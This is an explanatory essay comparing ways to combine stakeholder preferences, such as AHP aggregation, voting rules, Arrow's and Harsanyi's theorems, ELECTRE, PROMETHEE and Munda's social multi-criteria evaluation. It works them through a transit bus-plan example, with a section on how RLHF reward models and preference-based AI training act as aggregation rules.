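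To combine judgements, practitioners use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root. With the ordinary average, the result can depend on which way round the question is asked. The budget office's weights imply that cost is 7 times as important as access, and the residents' weights imply that it is one eighth as important. The average of 7 and 1/8 is about 3.6, which suggests that the two groups together care more about cost. If the analyst instead asks how many times as important access is as cost, the answers are 1/7 and 8. Their average is about 4.1, which suggests that the groups care more about access. The geometric means for the two questions are about 0.94 and 1.07, which are reciprocals, so the wording makes no difference.

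Forman and Peniwati cite a proof by Aczél and Saaty that only the geometric mean has this reciprocal property and two others. The first is that if everyone gives the same answer, the combined answer must be that answer. The second is that if everyone judges one ratio to be t times as large as another, the combined ratio must also be t times as large.

For the three groups in the bus example, the geometric mean gives weights of 0.43 for cost, 0.33 for access and 0.24 for air quality, and Plan C beats Plan A by 61.4 to 54.9. Both routes give these weights if the groups' pairwise answers match their weights exactly. Access gets less than the 0.37 it had under ordinary averaging, because low numbers pull a geometric mean down more than high numbers pull it up, and two of the three groups gave access a low weight. If one group gave a criterion zero weight, its combined weight would also be zero,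 whatever weights the other groups gave it.

Merging judgements can also produce a ranking that every member disagrees with. In an example by Forman and Peniwati, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two of them consider the second option twice as good, while the third considers the first option 99 times as good. The geometric mean of their judgements makes the first option 2.9 times as good. Much the same happens on the second criterion, with a different person giving the extreme answer. On the last criterion, all three consider the second option 9 times as good. The second option scores higher in each person's own totals, but the first scores higher in the merged matrix. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer an option if every member does.

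Such extreme answers are rare, and AHP's usual scale stops at 9. But *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) describes a similar conflict with no answer more extreme than 2. Two people compare five options, and both rank the first option highest, at 23.1 per cent against 22.4 for the second. If the analyst merges their matrices before applying Saaty's eigenvector method, the second option wins by 23.1 to 22.7.

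The conflict cannot arise if the analyst derives the weights from the geometric mean of each row instead of the eigenvector. The two methods give the same weights for three criteria, so the conflict can arise only when an authority has more than three criteria and uses the eigenvector. Bozóki and Csató note that nobody has yet studied how often the conflict occurs in practice.

Forman and Peniwati reply that the Pareto principle is irrelevant when people give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation, because the group then acts as one new individual. This argument may apply to a team of engineers estimating the same thing. But the budget office and the residents have different values and have not agreed to give them up, so on this advice the authority should let each group reach its own result before combining the results.

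There is less agreement on how to average the results. Forman and Peniwati allow either the arithmetic or the geometric mean for priorities, and note that the arithmetic mean is more familiar to people. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) rejects the arithmetic mean because, it argues, only the ratios between weights are meaningful. This is a good argument if the combined weights are the final product. But the authority wants to compare plans, and for that purpose the arithmetic mean has a clear interpretation, because each plan's score under the averaged weights equals the average of the scores it gets under each group's weights.

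### Five rules and two winners

The following table applies the main rules to the groups' scores and rankings, counting the groups equally.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 53.3 | 36.7 | 59.7 | C |
| Lowest score with any group | 15 | 10 | 57 | C |
| Product of the scores | 78,000 | 16,000 | about 212,000 | C |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
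| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |

Under averaging, a ten-point gain for one group offsets a ten-point loss for another, however badly off the second group already is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so averaging ranks them equally.

The worst-off-group rule compares plans only by their lowest score. It protects the residents from Plan A, which scores 15 with them, but gives no weight to what the other groups gain. Even if Plan A scored a perfect 100 with both the budget office and the business association, the rule would still choose Plan C. The rule also defines the worst-off group by its satisfaction with a plan, which is different from being badly off in life. For example, Plan C's lowest score comes from the budget office, which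 few people would call the most vulnerable group in the city.

The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The analyst decides what each group would get if negotiations failed, subtracts this fallback from the group's score for each plan, and multiplies the groups' gains together. The table uses a fallback of zero for every group. The rule favors evenly spread gains, though less strictly than the worst-off-group rule. In the example by Halpern and colleagues, the product is 4 when two people get 2 each, and 3 when one gets 3 and the other gets 1.

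A fallback of zero is convenient but probably unrealistic, because it assumes that if the groups fail to agree, they get a network as bad as the worst plan on every criterion. In their bargaining code, Turan and colleagues used a different fallback, called random dictator, in which a randomly chosen participant decides alone. In the bus example, this would give Plan A a two-thirds chance of being chosen and Plan B a one-third chance. The expected scores would be 56.7 for the budget office, 50 for the association and 36.7 for the residents. Only Plan C gives every group a higher score than random dictator does, but the budget office gains just a third of a point.

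Their roadmap also allows the result to be a lottery over plans. With random dictator as the fallback, the best lottery gives Plan C about a 75 per cent chance and Plan A about 25 per cent, which raises the budget office's expected score to 62.7 and lowers the residents' to 47.7. It would be hard to tell residents that the city had chosen their bus service by lottery. With a fallback of zero, no lottery does better than choosing Plan C outright.

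The last two rules use only rankings. Under majority rule, the groups vote on each pair of plans, and Plan A beats each of the others by two votes to one. In a Borda count, each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its last. Plan A gets 4 points (2 + 2 + 0) and Plan C gets 3 (1 + 1 + 1).

These two rules are familiar and easy to check by hand, and because they use only each group's ranking of the plans, a group gains no extra influence by feeling strongly. But this means the association's 1.5-point preference for Plan A offsets the residents' 43.5-point preference for Plan C over Plan A. A majority of groups may also represent a small minority of the people affected.

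The five rules disagree only because of that small preference. If the association raised its rating of cleaner air from 60 swing points to 70, it would rank Plan C first. Plan C would then win the majority vote and get 4 Borda points against Plan A's 3, so all five rules would choose it. The authority should therefore settle that rating before anyone argues about which rule is fairest.

### What one group's points are worth to another

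Each group's scores run from 0, for an imaginary network that is worst on every criterion, to 100, for one that is best on every criterion. Averaging the scores treats the difference between these two networks as equally important to all three groups, which the shared scale does not establish. The residents could well object that they depend on the buses and the business association doesn't.

Changing one group's scale shows how much each rule relies on such comparisons. Doubling all the budget office's scores or adding 100 to all the residents' scores leaves each group's preferences the same, but either change can alter the winner.

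| Rule | Original scores | Budget office's scores doubled | 100 added to residents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | C | A | C |
| Lowest score | C | C | A |
| Product | C | C | A |
| Majority | A | A | A |
| Borda | A | A | A |

The ranking of plans by average score depends on the size of each group's points but not on where each group sets its zero. Adding 100 to the residents' scores raises every plan's average by the same 33.3 points. Doubling the budget office's scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its group weight.

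The worst-off-group rule works only if the groups' levels are comparable, so that 57 for the budget office is worse than 58.5 for the residents. Adding 100 to the residents' scores means they can never be the worst-off group, so the rule no longer protects them.

The choice of plan does not depend on the scale of a group's points, because doubling the budget office's scores doubles the product for every plan. But it does depend on the fallback. Adding 100 to the residents' scores has the same effect as setting their fallback at −100. That fallback might be realistic if failing to agree meant having no buses, which could be a disaster for people without cars and an inconvenience for everyone else. The residents would then have the most to lose, and the rule would choose the plan they like least. Hard bargaining could plausibly end this way, but that is a poor reason to call the result fair.

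This also limits AHP's geometric mean. When an analyst applies it to the groups' scores, it ranks plans in the same order as the product with a zero fallback. Forman and Peniwati warn that the geometric mean requires a ratio scale, on which zero means none at all and one score can be twice another. The bus scores are on an interval scale, so a zero doesn't mean none at all.

An analyst might try to make the groups comparable by giving each group's favourite plan 100 points and its least favourite 0. Plan C still has the best average, with 76.9 points against 66.7 for Plan A. But this adjustment stretches the association's scores the most, since they originally covered only 45 points. This in effect gives the association a group weight of 0.43 and each of the other groups less than 0.30, only because the association cared least about which plan won. Every way of rescaling the groups' scores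 before averaging them sets group weights, even if the analyst doesn't describe it that way.

Majority rule and the Borda count avoid these comparisons by discarding the scores. But the Borda count still treats every step down a ranking as the same size, for every group and at every position.

### Arrow's theorem

Rules that use only rankings have a different problem. Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about procedures that turn any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking without cycles. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no such procedure can meet all of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out:

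- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any coherent rankings that the voters might have.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

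Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose the budget office ranked the plans A, C, B, the association C, B, A, and the residents B, A, C. Plan A would beat C, C would beat B, and B would beat A, each by two votes to one. The groups' actual rankings don't produce a cycle, so the theorem doesn't count against the majority's choice of Plan A. But the authority cannot promise in advance that a majority vote will produce a winner.

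The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence because the ranking of Plan B can affect how Plans A and C compare. If the residents changed their ranking from B, C, A to C, B, A, Plan C would tie with Plan A at 4 points, although no group had changed its preference between those two plans.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this is a reason to relax the independence condition, because the condition stops a voting rule from taking into account how strong people's preferences are. His weaker version lets the overall order of two options depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this version along with several other conditions that nearly all voting rules in use meet.

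Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of voters. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended the result to finite numbers of voters by adding the requirement that small changes in people's preferences not affect the outcome too much. The accompanying conditions matter because other rules also satisfy the weaker independence condition. Gendler (2024) considers such rules in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

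With only three plans, the number of plans ranked between two others is a crude measure of how strongly a group prefers one to the other. Both the budget office and the association rank A directly above C, so Borda treats a preference of 23 points and one of 1.5 points as equally strong. The scores the authority already has are a better measure.

Advocates of AHP give a similar reply to Arrow. Peniwati (1999), in *An Unifying Theory for Social Choice and Synergitic Group Decision Making*, argues that the theorem concerns rankings, whereas AHP uses ratio scales, which contain more information. This is true, but Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains when a rule can use the strength of each person's preferences if it has no basis for comparing them between people. Averaging escapes the theorem only by assuming that the groups' points are comparable, and the product escapes it only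 by using the fallback in every comparison. Von Solms, writing about group decisions with AHP, finds no satisfactory unique rule for combining the views of people who differ widely, and leaves open whether AHP can provide one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 supports weighted sums, but only if preferences about risk meet three conditions. First, each person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This means that each outcome has a number, its utility for that person, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. Second, society's preferences must satisfy the same axioms. Third, society must be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant. The weights can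 all be positive if society must also prefer an option whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify evaluating AI systems by a weighted sum of people's utilities. For the transit authority, the theorem is a reason to prefer an average to the worst-off-group rule.

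The difference appears if the authority considers tossing a coin between Plans A and B. The expected scores would be 45 for the budget office, 42.5 for the association and 47.5 for the residents. The worst-off-group rule therefore gives the coin toss 42.5, compared with 15 for Plan A and 10 for Plan B. It prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which the axioms of expected utility forbid. (It still prefers Plan C to the toss.)

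Some people see this as an argument against Harsanyi's conditions. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might reasonably prefer tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes to choosing one directly, since the toss gives both sides a fair chance. A weighted sum rates the toss as no better than either outcome, so it cannot reflect this preference. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that the toss changes nothing once the coin has landed, because one group is still stuck with a plan it dislikes. They can also say that if people value having had a chance, their utilities should already include this. The first reply seems inadequate for a public body, which may have to explain to the losers how it reached its decision.

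The bus scores may also not be utilities in Harsanyi's sense. The residents give Plan C 58.5 points, Plan B 80 and Plan A 15. If these were utilities, the residents would be indifferent between Plan C for certain and a gamble with a 67 per cent chance of Plan B and a 33 per cent chance of Plan A. Nobody has asked them about gambles. If they would want much better odds before risking Plan A, then 58.5 understates Plan C's utility to them. A cautious budget office's score could understate it in the same way, so correcting the scores could help Plan C with more than one group.

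Even if the scores were suitable, the theorem would not determine how much each group should count, because doubling a person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the sum unchanged. Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weights as given. Harsanyi's conditions allow a residents' group weight of 0.1, with which Plan A would win, or 0.8, with which Plan B would win. The authority therefore still has to defend its group weights on other grounds.

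Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that an AI system can limit harm while still using a weighted sum, by maximising the sum subject to a bound on how much any person or group may lose. The tightest possible bound gives the worst-off the most protection. The authority could do something similar by ruling out every plan that scores below 20 with any group. This would eliminate plans A and B, and C would win even with a residents' group weight of 0.1. The authority would have to justify the limit of 20, which again requires comparable scores. Outranking methods also use limits, but apply them to individual criteria when comparing two plans.

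### Keeping the groups side by side

The authority can also choose not to combine the groups' scores. Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA), a method from transport planning, identifies the stakeholders early and lets each group choose its own criteria as well as its own weights. Each group then evaluates the plans separately, and the participants look for a compromise using a chart of how every plan does with every group. The table of nine scores from the bus example would serve the same purpose.

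Huang (2023), in *Robust Stakeholder-Based Group-Decision Making Framework*, explains that MAMCA discourages group weights because an overall total lets one group's satisfaction offset another's dissatisfaction. The separate results also show details that are lost in a total, such as how little the association would mind Plan C.

Comparing groups can miss disagreements within them. For *Engaging stakeholders in construction transport policy*, Huang, Brusselaers and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 people living near a building site in Brussels and sorted them by their main concerns, such as noise, air quality and access for traffic. As on the Bochum campus, people with different priorities still agreed on a good deal, and most favoured cleaner deliveries, especially electric concrete trucks.

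Huang reports that participants and facilitators normally cannot identify an acceptable compromise from the groups' rankings of the plans alone. He proposes an optimisation model that calculates, for each plan, the smallest changes to the groups' criterion weights that would move it up their rankings. The model also checks whether the new weights keep each group's criteria in their original order.

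The same calculation for Plan C gives very different answers for the three groups:

| Group | Smallest shift that makes Plan C its joint first choice |
|---|---|
| Business association | 0.014 from cost to access |
| Budget office | 0.22 from cost to air quality |
| Residents without cars | 0.15 from access to air quality |

All three groups would still give the most weight to the same criterion as before. For Plan A to become the residents' first choice, by contrast, the residents would have to shift about 0.40 of their weight from access to cost, which would make cost their most important criterion. Plan C is therefore much more promising for negotiation.

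Huang justifies changing the weights by arguing that elicited weights are subjective and imprecise. This is convincing for the association, whose weight on cost varies by far more than 0.014 between elicitation methods. It is less convincing for the residents, because a facilitator who asks them to move 0.15 of their weight away from access is asking them to care less about access, and should tell them so. The calculation is best used to show which groups would have to compromise and by how much.

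MAMCA provides no way to choose a plan if the talks fail. The old network may keep running, which favours whichever group is happiest with it. Or the authority may choose a plan itself, which still gives some groups more influence than others, but without a published rule that anyone could challenge.

The rule that applies if negotiations fail also affects how the groups negotiate. If everyone knows that the authority will then hold a majority vote, the budget office and the association can wait for Plan A and have little reason to discuss Plan C. If everyone knows that it will use the average score, the budget office can expect Plan C and has more reason to look for a cheaper version of it. The authority should therefore announce a deadline and a fallback rule before the groups see the results.

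### Aggregation in AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences face the same choice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of 26 people from academic communities. They asked each person to compare pairs of possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts, with each result described by its outcomes on six objectives. An algorithm chose each new pair based on the person's earlier answers, and it needed about 40 comparisons per person to work out the weights.

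| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

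The researchers then trained an allocation policy to score highly under these average weights. In simulations based on data from 2019, it achieved 95 per cent of the best possible score, which would have required knowing the future. Current US policy achieved 66 per cent. The new policy gained 10.1 life years per donor instead of 4.5 and raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas from 58.8 to 66.2 per cent. Hearts travelled an average of 731 miles instead of 610.

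These are large improvements, and most of them would probably please people with quite different weights. But the 95 per cent figure measures success using the average weights, so it can't show how satisfied each respondent would be. The weights for biologically disadvantaged patients had a standard deviation of 0.16 around an average of only 0.10, which suggests that a few respondents gave this objective much more weight than the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible, but they don't test a worst-off or product rule.

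They also point out that averaging requires everyone's weights to be normalised in the same way. Their formula scales each person's weights so that the squares of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, add up to 1. In the bus example, this would give the association a group weight of 0.39, the budget office 0.32 and the residents 0.29. People who spread their weight evenly count for more than people who care mainly about one thing, so a technical convention can reduce the residents' influence without anyone intending it. Plan C would still win, but its lead over Plan A would shrink from 6.3 points to 4.7.

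Aggregation is harder to see in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to a prompt and say which they prefer. Developers usually pool these answers to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that should predict people's choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this standard approach treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion. When annotators really do disagree, the reward model is combining their preferences, even if its developers think of it as making a prediction. An and Du (2026) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, acts as an aggregation rule.

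Researchers have found that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the standard method of training reward models ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Many developers first replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's choice. The method then ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts the pairwise contests that each response wins.

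If the three bus plans were responses and the three groups were annotators, both versions would put Plan A first. Training on the unprocessed answers would give Plan A a reward of about 0.47, Plan C 0 and Plan B −0.47. The next stage of training can widen this lead until the language model proposes Plan A almost every time. A setting called β controls how strongly this stage favours plans with higher rewards. If the model initially proposed each plan equally often, after this stage it would propose Plan A 50 per cent of the time at a β of 1, and 90 per cent at a β of 5.

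Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises over divisive options. The bus example is an exception, because Plan C is a good compromise due to how strongly the groups prefer some plans to others, which pairwise choices don't record. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, skips the reward model and looks for the policy that does best in pairwise comparisons against any rival. It handles majority cycles better by mixing several responses, but it would also choose Plan A here, since A beats each of the other plans.

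Real reward models also differ from the ideal because they calculate scores from features that different responses share, so a change that fits one comparison better can make another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. The Borda count and the other rules in the bus example would never do that.

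If each annotator makes only one comparison, a developer cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator are enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, to work out which kinds of people there are and how common each kind is. The developer can then deliberately choose between an average, a product or another rule. Some researchers instead train several reward models, each for a different part of the population, and let the system offer a range of answers. This resembles MAMCA's separate results and works well when each user can take a different answer, which is not possible with a bus network.

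## Comparing plans by outranking

Plan A's average total is 53.3 points, of which 43.3 come from its low cost and none from access. Outranking methods limit this kind of compensation. They compare plans two at a time and check whether enough criteria favour the first plan and whether any criterion counts too strongly against it.

Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed outranking methods in France in the 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, traces them to practical difficulties with value scores. To put every plan on one scale, an analyst needs to know in detail how people would trade each criterion against the others, and people often can't say. Roy's methods require less detail. One plan outranks another if there are enough arguments that it is at least as good, and no essential reason to reject that conclusion.

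Sometimes neither of two plans passes this test against the other. Roy called such plans incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena*, give the example of a small economy car and a luxury car, whose prices are too far apart for a sensible comparison, although an additive total would still rank them.

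Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, illustrate the case against full compensation with two options scored out of ten on four equally weighted criteria. The first option leads by 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points on three criteria and trails by 3.1 on the fourth. The additive formula puts it ahead, by 8.125 to 8.100, because the three small advantages together outweigh the one large disadvantage. If the second option's score on the third criterion rises from 7.3 to 7.5, the second option ranks first. A defender of the formula could answer that nobody should treat totals this close as a clear result, but that addresses only the sensitivity to small errors, not the objection that small advantages can offset a large disadvantage.

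### ELECTRE I on the bus plans

Roy's family of methods is called ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality". In ELECTRE I, the oldest and simplest version, the analyst first calculates a concordance index for each ordered pair of plans. This is the total weight of the criteria on which the first plan does at least as well as the second. The table uses the three groups' average weights of 0.433 for cost, 0.367 for access and 0.2 for air quality.

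| Comparison | Criteria in favour | Concordance | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | cost, air quality | 0.633 | 100 (access) |
| A over C | cost | 0.433 | 55 (access) |
| B over A | access | 0.367 | 100 (cost) |
| B over C | access | 0.367 | 100 (air quality) |
| C over A | access, air quality | 0.567 | 55 (cost) |
| C over B | cost, air quality | 0.633 | 45 (access) |

The analyst then sets a threshold that the index has to reach for one plan to outrank another. With a threshold of 0.6, Plans A and C each outrank Plan B, and neither A nor C outranks the other.

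The second test measures discordance, the strength of the case against the first plan. Suppose the authority adds a veto that stops a plan from outranking another if it is 80 or more points worse on any criterion. Plan A trails B by 100 points on access, so it no longer outranks B. Plan C trails by only 45, so it still outranks B. No advantage elsewhere can offset a veto, so Plan A would not outrank B even if it cost nothing to run.

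The shortlist depends on which rule the analyst uses. Bouyssou describes the usual rule, which selects the smallest set of plans such that none outranks another and every plan outside the set is outranked by one inside it. That set is A and C. The Department for Communities and Local Government instead keeps the plans that outrank at least one other and that no plan outranks, which leaves only C. Under the usual rule, Plan A stays on the shortlist despite the veto on access, which would disappoint residents who expected the veto to protect them from that plan. The veto only stops A from eliminating B, which C eliminates anyway.

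A veto of 80 value points also measures harm poorly, because the worst plan on access scores 100 points below the best even if they differ by a single bus stop. The authority should state the veto in real units, such as the number of people who would lose a stop within walking distance. ELECTRE allows this because it compares plans on one criterion at a time and does not need a common scale.

### Weights as votes

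Bouyssou likens an ELECTRE weight to the number of votes given to a criterion, and the concordance threshold to a qualified majority. Unlike a swing weight, this number would stay the same if a cheaper supplier of buses halved the differences in cost. The authority therefore cannot simply use its swing weights in ELECTRE. The table above does so only for illustration.

Treating the averaged rates of exchange as votes produces rules that none of the groups asked for. With a threshold of 0.6, cost forms a winning majority with either of the other criteria, but access and air quality together reach only 0.567, so no plan can outrank another without doing at least as well on cost. The difference between the weights for access (0.367) and air quality (0.2) has no effect.

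Bouyssou recommends finding suitable weights by asking a group to compare imaginary but realistic plans that differ only moderately. For example, one network might be somewhat better on access and air quality, and another somewhat cheaper. If the group considers the first at least as good as the second but not the reverse, the combined weight of access and air quality must reach the threshold, and the weight of cost alone must fall below it. Several such answers narrow the weights and the threshold to a range that the analyst can explore.

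The analyst sets the veto by asking a similar question. The group imagines a network that beats its rival on everything except access, where it is among the worst possible and the rival is among the best. If the group still considers the first network at least as good as its rival, access does not need a veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap in access until the group considers the first network at least as good, and sets the veto slightly above that gap.

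### Allowing for small differences

In ELECTRE I, a plan that trails slightly on a criterion loses all of that criterion's weight. Later versions use two more thresholds to avoid this. The indifference threshold is the largest difference that people can ignore, and the preference threshold is the difference beyond which one plan is clearly better. A plan that trails by less than the indifference threshold keeps the criterion's full weight. Between the two thresholds, it keeps a fraction that shrinks as the gap grows, and beyond the preference threshold it gets none.

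Figueira and colleagues set these thresholds at 1 and 2 points in their example. The second option, which trails by 1.2 on two criteria, keeps 80 per cent of the weight of each. Its concordance index is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90 (the paper prints 0.80), against 0.75 for the first option. Changing the score of 7.3 to 7.5 no longer makes a difference. Such thresholds would be useful for plans from an AI system whose forecasts are uncertain. If the system could estimate access only to within five points, an indifference threshold of five would keep smaller gaps from changing the result.

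ELECTRE III, the most widely used version for ranking, also makes the veto gradual. The discordance d on a criterion rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. Where d is greater than the concordance index c on any criterion, the method reduces c to a lower figure, the credibility of the outranking:

credibility = c × product of (1 − d) / (1 − c) over those criteria

With thresholds of 10, 30 and 80 points for the bus plans, Plan C trails A by 55 points on cost, so d is (55 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.5. This is less than C's concordance of 0.567, so the credibility of C over A is also 0.567. Plan A trails C by 55 points on access, so d is again 0.5. This exceeds A's concordance of 0.433, so the credibility of A over C drops to 0.38. The credibility of C over B is 0.63, and the other three comparisons have a credibility of zero.

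The analyst still has to choose a cutting level. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) states that this level is commonly between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, Plan C outranks both other plans, but at 0.6, A and C are incomparable again.

### PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, turns the pairwise comparisons into a ranking. With its simplest preference function, the plan that does better on a criterion gets that criterion's whole weight, however small the difference. A plan's positive flow is the average weight it gets against the other plans, its negative flow is the average weight they get against it, and its net flow is the positive flow minus the negative flow.

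| | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Plan B | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Plan C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one plan above another only if the positive and negative flows agree, so it can leave plans incomparable. PROMETHEE II ranks plans by net flow and always gives a complete order, which here is C, A, B. With the simplest preference function, PROMETHEE II is a Borda count in which the criteria are the voters and each criterion's weight is its number of ballots.

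Gallazzi and colleagues find PROMETHEE easier to understand than ELECTRE and less reliant on technical parameters. But this form of PROMETHEE has no veto, so Plan A's deficit of 100 points on access counts against it no more than a deficit of one point would. The fuller versions add indifference and preference thresholds, which can reintroduce compensation. If the indifference threshold is 0 and preference grows in proportion to the difference up to 100 points, the net flows become 0.15 for C, 0.05 for A and −0.20 for B, which are the additive totals on another scale. An authority that chose PROMETHEE to limit compensation would need to check which preference function its software uses.

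### Outranking with several groups

The calculations so far merge the groups' weights first, but the authority could instead apply ELECTRE I to each group separately. With a threshold of 0.6 and no veto, the budget office's weights put A above C and C above B, and the residents' weights give the opposite order. For the association, A and C both outrank B, but neither outranks the other, because cost carries exactly half of its weight. A and C therefore each have one group's support against the other, and A loses the majority it won on total scores.

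A common group version of PROMETHEE runs the method twice. Each group's own weights first produce a set of net flows.

| Group | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Business association | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Residents without cars | −0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The second run applies the group weights, treating each group as a criterion and its net flows as scores. With equal group weights and the simplest preference function, A and C tie at 0.17. Averaging the groups' net flows instead gives the earlier result, with C first at 0.20.

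### Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation

In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation (SMCE)* (2003), the economist Giuseppe Munda proposed a broader procedure for public decisions that covers the whole evaluation, including who takes part and where the criteria come from. His 2017 report for the European Commission, *Dealing with Fairness in Public Policy Analysis*, gives the example of finding sites for wind farms. Investors would look at wind speeds and costs. Villagers might add noise, the view of an ancient monument, or jobs that keep young people in the area, and each of these concerns can become a criterion.

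Munda keeps two tables. One shows how each option performs on the criteria, and the other how each group rates each option, in words from "very bad" to "very good". The second is necessary because a group can agree to employment as a criterion without controlling the employment figures.

In *Searching for the “Social Compromise Solution”*, Munda (2008) uses an algorithm to measure how far apart the groups' ratings are and join similar groups into coalitions. For each coalition, the analyst then finds the ranking of the options with the most support across all pairwise comparisons. These comparisons use only the order of the options.

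Majority comparisons alone would let any coalition with more than half the votes dictate the result. Munda therefore adds a veto based on a theorem by Hervé Moulin. A coalition with a given share of the groups can block any set of options that makes up less than that share of the list. The number of options it can strike out is

vetoes = (number of options × coalition's share, rounded up) − 1

Munda's illustration has six groups and seven options. Two groups form one coalition and four form another, with nearly opposite rankings. By the formula, the small coalition can strike out its two worst options and the large one its four worst, which leaves two options near the middle of the list. (Munda's own rounding gives one veto and three, but he recommends the same two options.)

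He also applied the procedure to a dispute over a wind farm in Catalonia, with seven options and ten participants. A layout called CBST tied for first place on the technical criteria, but a coalition of one municipality and three local campaigns ranked it last or next to last and vetoed it. Munda concluded that two other layouts, L and R, were the only options defensible on both technical and social grounds. Building nothing, the coalition's first choice, came last on the technical criteria and was unacceptable to most participants. One of the developers rated both L and R extremely bad, but that developer was too isolated to block them.

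In the bus example, this rule would not protect the residents. They are one of three groups, so their share of three plans is exactly one, and the formula gives them no veto. The budget office and the association rank the plans in the same order and can together strike out B. Plan A survives, although the residents give it 15 points. If the residents' group weight were even slightly above a third, they could strike out A, leaving only C. A longer list would give them a veto without any change in group weights, but a planner could get around it by submitting three near-copies of Plan A along with B and C, because the residents could veto only one of the copies.

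### Disputed thresholds and unfinished rankings

Critics object most often to the thresholds. With the average weights and the 80-point veto, a concordance threshold of 0.55 lets C outrank both other plans. At 0.6, C outranks only B, and at 0.65 no plan outranks any other. *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020) gives the usual range as 0.5 to 1 minus the smallest weight, which is 0.8 here, so all three values fall within it.

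The Department for Communities and Local Government works through an example with ten options and six criteria, tightening the thresholds in steps of 10 per cent. It calls this pattern essentially arbitrary but says reasonable alternatives seldom change the result much. The bus example is less stable partly because it has only three criteria, so a small change in the threshold can alter which combinations win. Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE better suited to problems with more than five criteria.

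Bouyssou replies that looking for the true value of a threshold makes little sense, because the decision maker is often an abstract body, such as a state or a firm, whose preferences are only partly formed. He treats thresholds as a convention that helps people structure their judgements, and says the analyst should always test how far the recommendation depends on them. This is a reasonable answer when one organisation is working out what it wants. It is weaker when groups are in conflict, because each can see which threshold favours its plan. The transit authority would have to agree on the thresholds before anyone saw the results.

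Outranking can also fail to produce a consistent order. With the budget office's weights and the 80-point veto, A outranks C and C outranks B, but A does not outrank B. Full cycles can also occur, for the same reason as in majority voting. Figueira and colleagues reply that this is a defect only if you decide in advance that preferences must be consistent in this way. ELECTRE I treats the plans in a cycle as a single plan, which is acceptable for a shortlist, but somebody still has to choose among those plans.

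An incomplete ranking leaves the final choice to whoever has the power to make it. If the method returns both A and C, officials close to the budget office can pick A and say that the analysis supported it. *Electre-Score* (2019) gives each plan a score, which earlier ELECTRE methods did not, but scoring removes the incomparability that Roy wanted to preserve.

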